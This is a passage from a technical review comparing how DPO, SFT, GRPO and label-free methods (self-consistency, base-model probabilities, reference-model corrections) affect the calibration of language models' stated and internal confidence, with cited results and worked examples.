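DPO has improved the model a little, but how often the model gives each figure still depends on how it answered before DPO. If the lower target had been 20% instead of 60%, training with squared error would have moved the model's answer to 55%, while DPO would still have left it answering "90%" nine times out of ten.

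Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. If each question's target were paired with every other figure, "75%" would lose every comparison with a target because it is never the target. If the preferred figure in each pair were instead the one nearer the target, "75%" would tie with "60%" and "90%".

If the model can distinguish the two kinds of question, however, it can learn to prefer "60%" to all other figures on the harder questions and "90%" on the easier ones. A loss on pairs can therefore teach a confidence level that the model can link to features of the question, but it doesn't average over questions the model can't distinguish. Calibration depends on that averaging because a model can rarely estimate its chance of being right exactly.

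### SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same questions

Xie and colleagues compared how SFT, DPO and GRPO affect a model's internal confidence. They trained Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, for 1,600 more steps with each method on examples from the same seven tasks. They measured confidence the same way as in their tests of five open models. The figures are averages over the tasks.

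| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did far better than GRPO and DPO on both measures of confidence. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO worsened AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write in their summary that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which brings an overconfident model's accuracy closer to its confidence. Higher accuracy cannot explain all of the drop, because on TriviaQA DPO cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy fell by about a point.

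After DPO, the model's confidence was almost always close to 0% or 100%. When Xie and colleagues sorted its TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence, the lowest four groups had an average confidence of 0%, although 14% to 27% of their answers were right. The highest five had an average of 100%, with 62% to 90% right. After SFT, average confidence rose gradually from 12% in the lowest group to 94% in the highest, while accuracy rose from 5% to 98%.

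The formula for the optimum predicts this difference. In the classification tasks, the chosen output was the right label, the rejected one was a wrong label picked at random, and $\beta$ was only 0.05. For two options that are right 70% and 30% of the time, the DPO optimum multiplies the starting odds in favour of the first by about 23 million, whereas the cross-entropy loss in SFT is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. However, the model's confidence was already close to 0% or 100% before this training, so the experiment shows that DPO failed to fix the problem but not that DPO caused it.

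The test may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. For mathematics and trivia answers, the rejected output was an empty string, which teaches a model to answer but not which answers to doubt. Almost all of the fall in average AUROC comes from the mathematics task, GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Over the other six tasks, the average was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. Empty strings don't fully explain this drop, because the trivia pairs also used them and AUROC on TriviaQA rose. All three methods used the answer key, so the comparison provides evidence about the losses but not about label-free training.

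### A score after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with stated confidence in *LOVEC*. They trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer, and DPO beat SFT by a wide margin.

GPT-4o rated each sentence from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, using retrieved evidence. In each pair, the chosen output contains those ratings as its scores. The rejected output has the same sentences, each with a different score chosen at random. Every model had one round of SFT on the chosen outputs, then a second round using SFT, DPO or GRPO. The GRPO reward used the logarithmic score.

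The table gives the ECE of the scores that the trained models assigned to fixed texts. This version of ECE allows for partly correct sentences. The models were trained only on WildHallucinations, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations.

| Model and test set | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WildHallucinations | 0.152 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 0.258 | 0.073 | 0.042 |
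| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 0.259 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildHallucinations | 0.122 | 0.013 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 9B, biographies | 0.251 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PopQA | 0.326 | 0.132 | 0.181 |

DPO had a lower error than SFT in every comparison, and a lower error than GRPO in four of six. This is the best evidence that training on pairs can set a level of confidence. The random rejected scores probably help because they can fall on either side of the target. If a sentence deserves a 7, some pairs reject a 10 and others reject a 3. Direct Confidence Alignment, which had mixed results, compared each target only with the figure the model had written.

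A numerical loss can be lowest at the right confidence level in theory and still train a model badly. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in SFT with a regression loss on the scores, ECE on WildHallucinations rose from 0.152 to 0.198 and the Brier score from 0.091 to 0.129.

They also looked at which scores each model assigned the highest probabilities after a correct sentence. All three models ranked 10 first. The GRPO model then ranked 9, 8, 7 and so on, the DPO model did the same with a few stray tokens in between, and the SFT model ranked 0 and 1 next. This example comes from a single sentence, but it suggests that the DPO model had learned something about the order of the scores even though its loss contains no numerical distances.

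DPO's advantage depended on good ratings. In one variant, a frozen copy of Llama 3 8B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, still with retrieved evidence. On fixed texts, DPO then had a slightly worse ECE than SFT on the same ratings (0.098 against 0.090), but a better Brier score (0.072 against 0.082). On texts the models wrote themselves, DPO's ECE was still slightly better (0.078 against 0.095).

The advantage also depended on the task. On TriviaQA's short questions, which the models had not trained on, DPO ranked answers better than SFT (AUROC 0.712 against 0.563) but had a higher ECE (0.069 against 0.020). Both variants of the method used outside evidence about correctness, so neither was label-free.

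### Repairs that use an answer key

One option is to let DPO miscalibrate the model and correct its confidence afterwards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which a model trained on preferences favours the chosen output more strongly than the human raters did. This tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

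Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is SFT on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They applied it to three models trained with DPO and one, Vicuna, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same datasets.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
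| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before on benchmarks of chat quality. On a dataset outside the training mix, fine-tuning still reduced ECE for all four models, but temperature scaling did slightly better for Llama and Vicuna. SFT with label smoothing lowers the training target for the right letter from 100% and splits the rest among the wrong letters. It helped much less, leaving Llama's ECE at 0.190.

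A second version also trains on the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but it needed an explicit penalty on calibration error, and its ECE was 0.090. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained with the penalty alone, the model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. It then had the same weakness as Model C in the first section.

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, intervene during DPO instead. They add a calibration term to the DPO loss for each token. If $c$ is the model's probability for its top token and $\tilde z$ is an estimate of whether that token is right, the term for a chosen response is

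$$\tilde z\,(1-c) + (1-\tilde z)\,c.$$

The estimate compares the model's probability for the correct token with its probability for the most likely wrong token, so computing it requires the right answer. The formula is the expected absolute error, which is not a proper score, as explained in the first section, so for a fixed $\tilde z$ the term is lowest at one extreme of confidence and never at the right level. Parikh and colleagues prove that the ideal version of the term, which uses true correctness instead of the estimate, is an upper bound on ECE. But reducing this bound doesn't guarantee that ECE reaches its minimum.

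In practice, the term helped moderately. Qwen3 4B's average ECE over five datasets was 0.250 after DPO and 0.212 with the added term, while accuracy improved or stayed within 1.4 points of DPO's. Cross-entropy with the same estimate gave 0.221, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the exact formula. When models were trained on one dataset and tested on others, CATTO had the lowest ECE on all five, 0.015 to 0.104 below DPO's.

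These errors are still large. Parikh and colleagues also tested the version of calibration-aware fine-tuning that includes the explicit penalty and got an average ECE of 0.229, far above the 0.047 to 0.099 that Xiao, Hou and colleagues report for it. The two studies used different models and data, and Parikh and colleagues had their model reason before answering. Neither repair has yet been shown to work equally well in both settings.

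### Repairs to the preference loss itself

Other repairs change the DPO loss without using correctness labels. Most of them address the missing finite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced IPO, the variant behind Direct Confidence Alignment. Its loss is the squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\left(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Label smoothing for preferences, also called conservative DPO, uses the DPO loss with a preference label below 100%. A label of 90% assumes that the rejected output would win one comparison in ten. Both methods have a finite optimum, but at very different distances from the starting model. The table gives the shift in log-odds at $\beta = 0.1$.

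| Loss | Chosen side always wins | Chosen side wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 22 |
| DPO with 90% labels | 22 | 15 |
| IPO | 5 | 4 |

A shift of 5 multiplies the odds by 148. In the earlier example, where "95%" was 12 times as likely as "62%", IPO would make "62%" about 12 times as likely as "95%". If "95%" had been 1,000 times as likely before training, it would still be almost seven times as likely after training. IPO sets the size of the change, so the final level of confidence again depends on the starting odds.

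The target is also the same for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, so a one-point correction still counts as much as a 75-point one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO limits the change in the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities, not how far each probability moves from its starting value. For the model that always states 95%, IPO would therefore leave "90%" nine times as likely as "60%", as DPO does.

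Cal-DPO fixes the drift in individual probabilities by adding two squared terms to the loss. These pull the chosen output's log-ratio towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected output's towards $-1/(2\beta)$. The chosen output should then become more probable than it was under the starting model, instead of just falling in probability more slowly than the rejected one.

Cal-DPO calibrates a model's implicit reward rather than its confidence. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues call a model calibrated when this reward, the log-ratio, has the same scale as the true reward, and they explicitly distinguish this from matching confidence to correctness. A model could satisfy their definition perfectly and still state 95% confidence in answers that are right half the time. Cal-DPO's training targets also suit long responses better than short confidence figures. At $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen output should become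 148 times as probable, which is impossible for a confidence figure whose initial probability is 5%.

Soft preference labels come closer to what calibration needs, because they can differ from pair to pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two ways to use them. In conservative DPO, the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference equals the label, so a 55% label shifts the model much less than a 95% label does. The paper's own method instead multiplies the difference between the log-ratios by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the label. Pairs with a 55% label then have little influence, but for any label above 50% the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so it again has no finite optimum.

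Conservative DPO reproduced the training data too faithfully, which is the paper's reason for preferring its own method. In a toy problem with 100 options, conservative DPO put its highest probability on a common but poor option. That is a fault in a model meant to produce the best output, but matching observed frequencies is much closer to the goal of calibration.

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) set each label to $\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the difference in quality between the two outputs and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the label approaches 100%. They used ratings of chat responses. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on AI ratings scored 7.53 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark with their method, 7.40 with DPO and 6.50 with IPO. IPO's lower score suggests that a finite optimum alone is not enough to make a good model. With noisier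 human votes, their method scored 7.23 and DPO scored 6.49.

They did not apply the idea to stated confidence, but doing so would restore the missing information about the size of errors. Let $m$ be the rejected figure's squared distance from the target minus the chosen figure's. For the model that always states 95%, take "75%" as the chosen figure and "60%" as the rejected one. Then $m$ is −0.0225 on questions with a target of 60% and 0.0675 on questions with a target of 90%. With $\gamma = 10$, the labels are 44% and 66%, which average 55%. By symmetry, "75%" also has an average label of 55% against "90%". Ordinary pairs that prefer the nearer figure give a tie in both comparisons, but these labels favour "75%", which is the right level. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum among the three figures multiplies the odds of "75%" against each of the others by about 8.5.

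This works as long as $\gamma$ is small enough for the sigmoid to be nearly a straight line over the range of margins, because the average label then follows the average squared error. The model may still need many such pairs before it writes "75%" often, since its initial tendencies remain in the formula. Each question also needs a target. An answer key can supply targets of 100% and 0%, and averaging over questions then favours the correct level of confidence because squared error is a proper score. Without a key, the model will learn whatever level the stand-in signal gives, whether or not it is correct.

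## Does a model's own confidence show whether it is right?

A stand-in signal can produce a calibrated model only if the signal itself matches accuracy, and unlabelled data cannot establish that it does.

### Two worlds with the same samples

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each, and on every question eight of the ten samples give one answer and two give another. In World 1, the majority answer is right on 800 questions. In World 2, the facts are different but the pre-training text is the same, and the majority answer is right on only 500. The model has the same weights in both worlds, so it produces the same samples and token probabilities.

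A researcher without an answer key would build the same preference pairs in both worlds, and DPO would produce the same trained model from them. If that model keeps giving the majority answers, its ECE depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence after training | ECE in World 1 | ECE in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 |

The two errors add up to at least 0.30, so the ECE is at least 0.15 in one of the worlds. Varying the confidence between questions doesn't lower this minimum, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Drawing more samples or replacing DPO with SFT or reinforcement learning doesn't help either, because any label-free method has the same data in both worlds.

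A researcher who trains the model to state 80% succeeds in World 1, but only because agreement happens to equal accuracy there. Zollo and colleagues, who calibrate confidence to self-consistency, express this dependence as an inequality. Among answers with confidence $c$, let $a$ be the share that are right and $s$ the average self-consistency. Then

$$|a - c| \le |s - c| + |a - s|.$$

Unlabelled data can reduce only the first term on the right. The second is 0 in World 1 and 0.30 in World 2.

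*Position* recommends combining training on self-consistency with a loss based on ground truth, to prevent trivial solutions. For example, a model could be perfectly self-consistent by answering "Paris" to every question.

### How closely agreement follows accuracy

Real models are often close to World 1 in mathematics and further from it on factual questions. Zollo and colleagues drew 100 samples per question from nine reasoning models. In mathematics, self-consistency had an average ECE of 0.037, about the same as their own procedure, which uses correctness labels (0.038). On question answering, self-consistency had an ECE of 0.144, and their procedure had 0.064.

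High accuracy probably explains part of the good result in mathematics. The models solved 81% to 95% of the GSM8K problems, and if a model is nearly always right and nearly always gives the same answer when asked again, its confidence must be close to its accuracy. On WebQuestions, a set of real search queries, the six models tested were right only 21% to 46% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect pre-training to create some link between agreement and accuracy. Suppose a base model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples on some kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of each such question's most common answer would reduce the model's loss. Pre-training should make an improvement this simple, so a well-trained base model should not stay miscalibrated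 in this way.

The argument requires the model to predict, before it writes the first word, how its own answers will be distributed, because it has to adjust the probabilities from that word onwards. It doesn't have to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would improve it, but the claim that pre-training finds these improvements is partly conjecture.

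They tested it on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, asking for answers as a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first, since a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style. Most of the label-free methods described earlier start from instruction-tuned models, so this reason for trusting agreement doesn't apply to them.

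### Errors that models repeat

Agreement is most misleading when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

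They then tested how well several signals separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how widely the meanings of samples vary) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
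| Classifier trained on labels, using internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was close to random guessing partly because the test selected errors on which the samples agree. But token probability was also close to random guessing, so switching from self-consistency to internal confidence would not solve the problem. The classifier, which was trained on correctness labels, did best.

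If self-consistency stands in for correctness, pairs of responses that share an answer would train the model to state even more confidence in errors it repeats across samples. Pairs with different answers would usually not affect these errors, because when all the samples agree, there is no different answer to use as the rejected response.

In a much smaller test, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra samples per question (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*). All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, against 0.956 and 0.937), though three samples allow only four levels of agreement.

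*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, after allowing for benchmark performance, models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts also repeated the same clinical mistakes more often. However, individual models did not make more mistakes on the concepts they applied most consistently.

Using a second model may help detect repeated errors more than drawing more samples from the first. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations to the classifier improved detection of these errors in all four models, but the combined classifier still needed labels for training.

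### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Another approach is to assume that the base model is calibrated and use its probabilities to correct the post-trained model, which is usually more overconfident.

In *BaseCal*, Tan and colleagues have the post-trained model write an answer, then run the question and answer through the model's base version. They use the average probability that the base model gives the answer's tokens as the confidence. For example, if the post-trained model gives an answer's two tokens probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96, and the base model gives them 0.80 and 0.60, the confidence falls from 97% to 70% while the answer stays the same.

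Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a linear map from the post-trained model's last layer to the base model's last layer. This version needs only the output layer of the base model at inference, and it was almost as well calibrated as the full version. The table gives the full version's ECE, averaged over instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 families. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

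| Dataset | Model's own token probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.143 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.078 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.084 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.082 |

Using the base model's probabilities greatly reduced calibration error on every dataset. It removed most of the error on TriviaQA and MMLU, and on MMLU it beat temperature scaling with labels. On the other three datasets, confidence was still off by 18 to 28 points on average. The assumption that the base model is calibrated therefore holds much better on some question sets than on others, and a user would need labels to know how well it holds on theirs.

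Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature for temperature scaling without using known answers. They pick the value that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

Their first attempt made the models underconfident, and they traced this to questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose the base model picks A with 60% confidence and gives B 20%, while the post-trained model picks B. The 60% is an estimate of how often the base model's answer is right, so it can't be used as the confidence for B. The 20% is probably too low, because post-training usually makes a model more accurate.

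Questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree also distort the temperature. Temperature scaling cannot change which option ranks first, so it can lower the top option's probability only by flattening the whole distribution. With two options, if the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than 50%, the best fit is an infinite temperature, which puts both options at 50%. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but with more than two it can fail if the base model favours the post-trained model's second choice.

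Their solution is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models give the same answer. On MMLU, this cut the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 from temperature scaling with labels. The reference can also be the base version of a different model. Using the Gemma 3 12B base model cut the ECE of GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

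A temperature fitted on questions where the models agree must also work on questions where they disagree, which the method cannot check without labels. On MMLU, Tan and colleagues obtained lower errors for all three of their models (0.038 to 0.047) than Luo and colleagues' method did (0.047 to 0.070).

### A contrary result on reasoning models

Zollo and colleagues tried the same idea with five Qwen3 reasoning models and got very different results. They took the base model's probabilities for the reasoning model's final answer alone and for its whole response, including the reasoning. The table compares these with self-consistency over 100 samples. The table's ECE uses squared gaps, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the previous table.

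| Dataset | ECE, base model, answer only | ECE, base model, whole response | ECE, self-consistency | AUROC, base model, whole response | AUROC, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.807 | 0.401 | 0.037 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.675 | 0.362 | 0.064 | 0.353 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.608 | 0.245 | 0.168 | 0.418 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.479 | 0.245 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.346 | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.429 | 0.718 |

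The base models did worse than self-consistency on every measure except whole-response ECE on WebQuestions. Their whole-response AUROCs were all below 0.5, so the models tended to give right answers lower probabilities than wrong ones. Training on preference pairs built from these probabilities would have reinforced the tendency to rank wrong answers above right ones.

The Qwen3 family is probably not the reason. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, found the Qwen3 8B base model well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.06. But in that study the base model chose its own answers, and its confidence was the probability it gave to a single letter.

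Zollo and colleagues' base models scored text they would not have written. On the three question-answering datasets, average response length ranged from about 530 to 1,740 tokens, and most of those tokens have little bearing on whether the final answer is right. A long response may get a low average probability just because its style of reasoning differs from the base model's.

Leaving out the reasoning creates a different problem, because the base model then has to judge the result of a calculation without seeing the steps. The reasoning models were right on 91% of the GSM8K problems on average, so an ECE of 0.807 means the base models gave very low probabilities to mostly right answers. Tan and colleagues mainly tested short factual answers, where neither problem is severe.

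The comparison methods also differed. Tan and colleagues compared the base model with token probabilities, stated confidence, self-judgements and semantic entropy, all of which did poorly on most of their datasets. Zollo and colleagues compared it with self-consistency over 100 samples, a much stronger alternative. Neither paper varies these conditions separately, but together with Nakkiran and colleagues' results, they suggest that base models are a reasonable stand-in when answers are short but a poor one when the reasoning is long.

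### When a reference model guarantees an improvement

Neither of these base-model methods comes with a guarantee. Kong and colleagues worked out when one is possible. They consider a strong but possibly miscalibrated model, the primary, and a weaker reference model that they assume is calibrated. A researcher wants to correct the primary's figures using both models' predictions on unlabelled cases.

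In their example, the primary and the reference each predict the probability that an investment will double in value. The primary predicts 10% for half of the cases (Group A) and 70% for the other half (Group B), so its average prediction is 40%. The reference always predicts 50%. If the reference is calibrated, the investment doubles in 50% of cases, so the primary's predictions are too low on average.

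Even without seeing any outcomes, we can tell that the two forecasters cannot both be calibrated. Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if the investment doubles. A trader could buy it from the primary at 10 cents in Group A and 70 cents in Group B, and sell it to the reference at 50 cents in both. The trader gains 40 cents on every case in Group A and loses 20 cents on every case in Group B, an average profit of 10 cents whatever the outcomes. This riskless profit (arbitrage) would be impossible if both forecasters were calibrated.

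To correct the primary, Kong and colleagues make the smallest change that removes the contradiction. The corrected predictions have to average 50%, and in terms of squared error the nearest such pair is 20% for Group A and 80% for Group B. If the investment really doubles in a share $a$ of the cases in Group A and $b$ in Group B, the Brier score improves by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.1-a)^2-(0.2-a)^2+(0.7-b)^2-(0.8-b)^2\big] = 0.1(a+b) - 0.09.$$

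A calibrated reference means that $a + b = 1$, so the improvement is always 0.01, whatever the individual values of $a$ and $b$.

Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if both would be calibrated under some possible set of outcomes. They prove that a correction that never worsens the expected score, and improves it in at least one possible case, exists if and only if the models are not mutually calibrated. When they are not, the smallest such correction improves the score whenever the reference model is calibrated, by at least the distance between the original and corrected predictions. The theorem applies to proper scoring rules that meet some mild technical conditions.

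The models must contradict each other for the same reason that label-free training fails in one of the two worlds. Suppose the reference always predicted 40%. The investment might double in exactly 10% of the cases in Group A and 70% of those in Group B. Both models would be calibrated, and any change to the primary's predictions would worsen its score. The primary might instead be badly calibrated, but we cannot tell from the predictions alone, so no correction is guaranteed to be safe.

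A guaranteed improvement in the score also does not guarantee calibration. If the investment doubles in half of the cases in each group, the original predictions are off by 40 and 20 points and the corrected ones by 30 points each. The Brier score improves from 0.35 to 0.34, but ECE stays at 0.30.

Real base models are not perfectly calibrated, so Kong and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect references. If $\epsilon$ is the reference's calibration error, the improvement is at least

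$$A - B\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $A$ is the gain guaranteed with a perfect reference and $B$ depends on how far the correction moves the predictions. A small enough error therefore leaves a guaranteed gain. But one can only measure $\epsilon$ with labels, and Kong and colleagues recommend choosing a reference from prior knowledge or with the help of a small labelled set. The theorem replaces labels for the primary model with an assumption about the reference, and that assumption needs evidence of its own.

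### What models learn when they train on labels

A model's own signals can be misleading, but training on labels is not certain to do better. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what such training teaches by training ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option.

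They compared these predictions with accuracy and consistency. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were on a single option, whether or not that option was right. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option, its accuracy on that question is close to 0 and its consistency is close to 1.

The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The models were trained with squared error on the true accuracies and tested on topics left out of training. Before training, their stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on these topics (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this increase may come from the trained models giving their predictions through a small added output instead of in words.

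On new topics in science and medicine, however, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, even though the models had been trained only on accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The largest errors were on questions where the model consistently picked a wrong option, and many of these questions still got high predictions.

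Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test topic, multiplication by a single digit, was very similar to the training topics, which included easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their predictions again followed consistency. Across all the test questions, predictions tended to be closer to accuracy when similar questions had appeared in training, and closer to consistency when they had not.

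The models learned to track consistency early in training. They later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but in science and medicine this did not carry over to new topics. Consistency is easy to read from the probabilities in a model's last layers, so Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with predictions taken from the middle of the network. These predictions still followed consistency, but in arithmetic they largely lost their special link to accuracy.

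The study is limited as evidence about DPO because its models answered without reasoning and were trained only to predict their accuracy, after which they could no longer answer questions. Correlations also don't measure calibration, since predictions can follow accuracy closely and still all be too high. Still, the results suggest that labels improve confidence most on questions similar to the labelled ones. A model trained on trivia labels may state better confidence on trivia but, on medical questions, still base its confidence on how consistent its answers are.

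Label-free training uses the consistency of a model's sampled answers from the start. Going without labels may therefore hurt it less on unfamiliar questions than a test on familiar questions would suggest. On familiar questions it misses the corrections that labels can teach, because a model's answers to a medical question are equally consistent whether it always gets the question right or always gets it wrong in the same way.

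Labels can also show how accurate answers are at a given level of agreement. In the two-worlds example, 100 labelled questions would be enough to tell the worlds apart, because accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points and the worlds differ by 30. The result would apply only to similar questions, since 80% agreement could mean 80% accuracy in trivia but 50% in medicine.

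## What withholding labels does to a comparison between methods

Suppose a researcher compares DPO with a new label-free method that trains on numerical targets. Which method works better can depend on whether the DPO baseline learns from pairs built with an answer key or with a stand-in signal such as self-consistency.

### The case for withholding labels, and the objection

If only DPO gets correctness labels, the two methods differ in information as well as training. DPO might then win because of the labels, even if the new method makes better use of the signal it has. Withholding the labels from DPO removes that explanation. The comparison without labels is also the relevant one for someone without an answer key, who could not train DPO on labelled pairs.

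The objection to withholding labels is that the baseline then tests DPO together with the signal that replaces the labels. If the baseline does badly, the reason may be that the loss on pairs cannot set a level of confidence, or that the signal ranked the outputs wrongly. If the new method uses a different signal, its lead over the baseline may come from that signal rather than from numerical training.

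The quality of the signal can change whether one loss looks better than another. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' tests on fixed texts, DPO's advantage over SFT in ECE disappeared when Llama 3 8B replaced GPT-4o as the rater.

The rule for building pairs also matters, even if the signal stays the same. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) sampled seven answers for each unlabelled example and built DPO pairs only where the most common answer's share exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 requires six of the seven answers to agree. Lowering it to 0.7, or five answers, added training data and improved accuracy, but lowering it to 0.3, or three answers, reduced accuracy. The loss was the same in each case, so a DPO baseline built with a threshold of 0.3 would have made DPO look worse than it is.

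### How published comparisons build the baseline

Van Niekerk and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO avoids part of this problem. Both methods learned from the same pairs, ranked by the model's internal confidence, so the signal alone can't explain why DPO raised ECE more often. But the comparison doesn't show whether DPO would also have done worse with good labels.

Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, compared a label-free numerical method with several baselines, two of which use DPO. Their method samples a group of responses to each question and computes an uncertainty target from how much the responses vary. It counts final answers such as "52" and "53" as different even though their wording is similar. Training then raises the probability of the stated uncertainties in the group, giving more weight to those nearer the target. It changes only the text that states the uncertainty.

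The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the half of Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct's answers with the highest stated confidence. Confidence-Supervised Fine-Tuning (CSFT) is Jang and colleagues' method of supervised fine-tuning on confidence figures.

| Method | Signal in the original method | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Confidence Alignment (DPO) | Token probabilities | 44.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
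| LOVEC with DPO | GPT-4o's ratings, with evidence | 46.0 | 66.0 | 48.0 |
| CSFT | Answer key | 38.0 | 74.0 | 54.0 |
| SAGE | Variation among samples | 57.0 | 74.0 | 65.0 |

SAGE did better than both DPO methods on all three datasets. But the methods differ in their signals as well as their losses, so the result is weak evidence against training on pairs.

Shi and colleagues also report far lower calibration errors for SAGE, including a Brier score of 0.020 on MATH-500. That figure cannot be the usual mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. Wrong answers in the more confident half made up 13% of all answers (26% of that half), and right answers in the less confident half made up at least another 12%. These answers alone would produce a Brier score of at least 0.06, whatever confidence level separates the two halves.

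The reported errors probably measure distance from SAGE's own uncertainty target. On MATH-500, the ECE fell from 0.546 before training to 0.024 after it, and the gap between average stated uncertainty and the average target fell from 0.526 to 0.021. A method trained on this target has a built-in advantage over baselines trained on something else. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns confidence with the model's behaviour rather than correctness.

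They also argue that two responses are too few to show how much a model's answers vary. This is true of pairs built from isolated responses. But if a researcher samples ten answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence figure in the chosen response, the pair contains the same information as a numerical target based on self-consistency.

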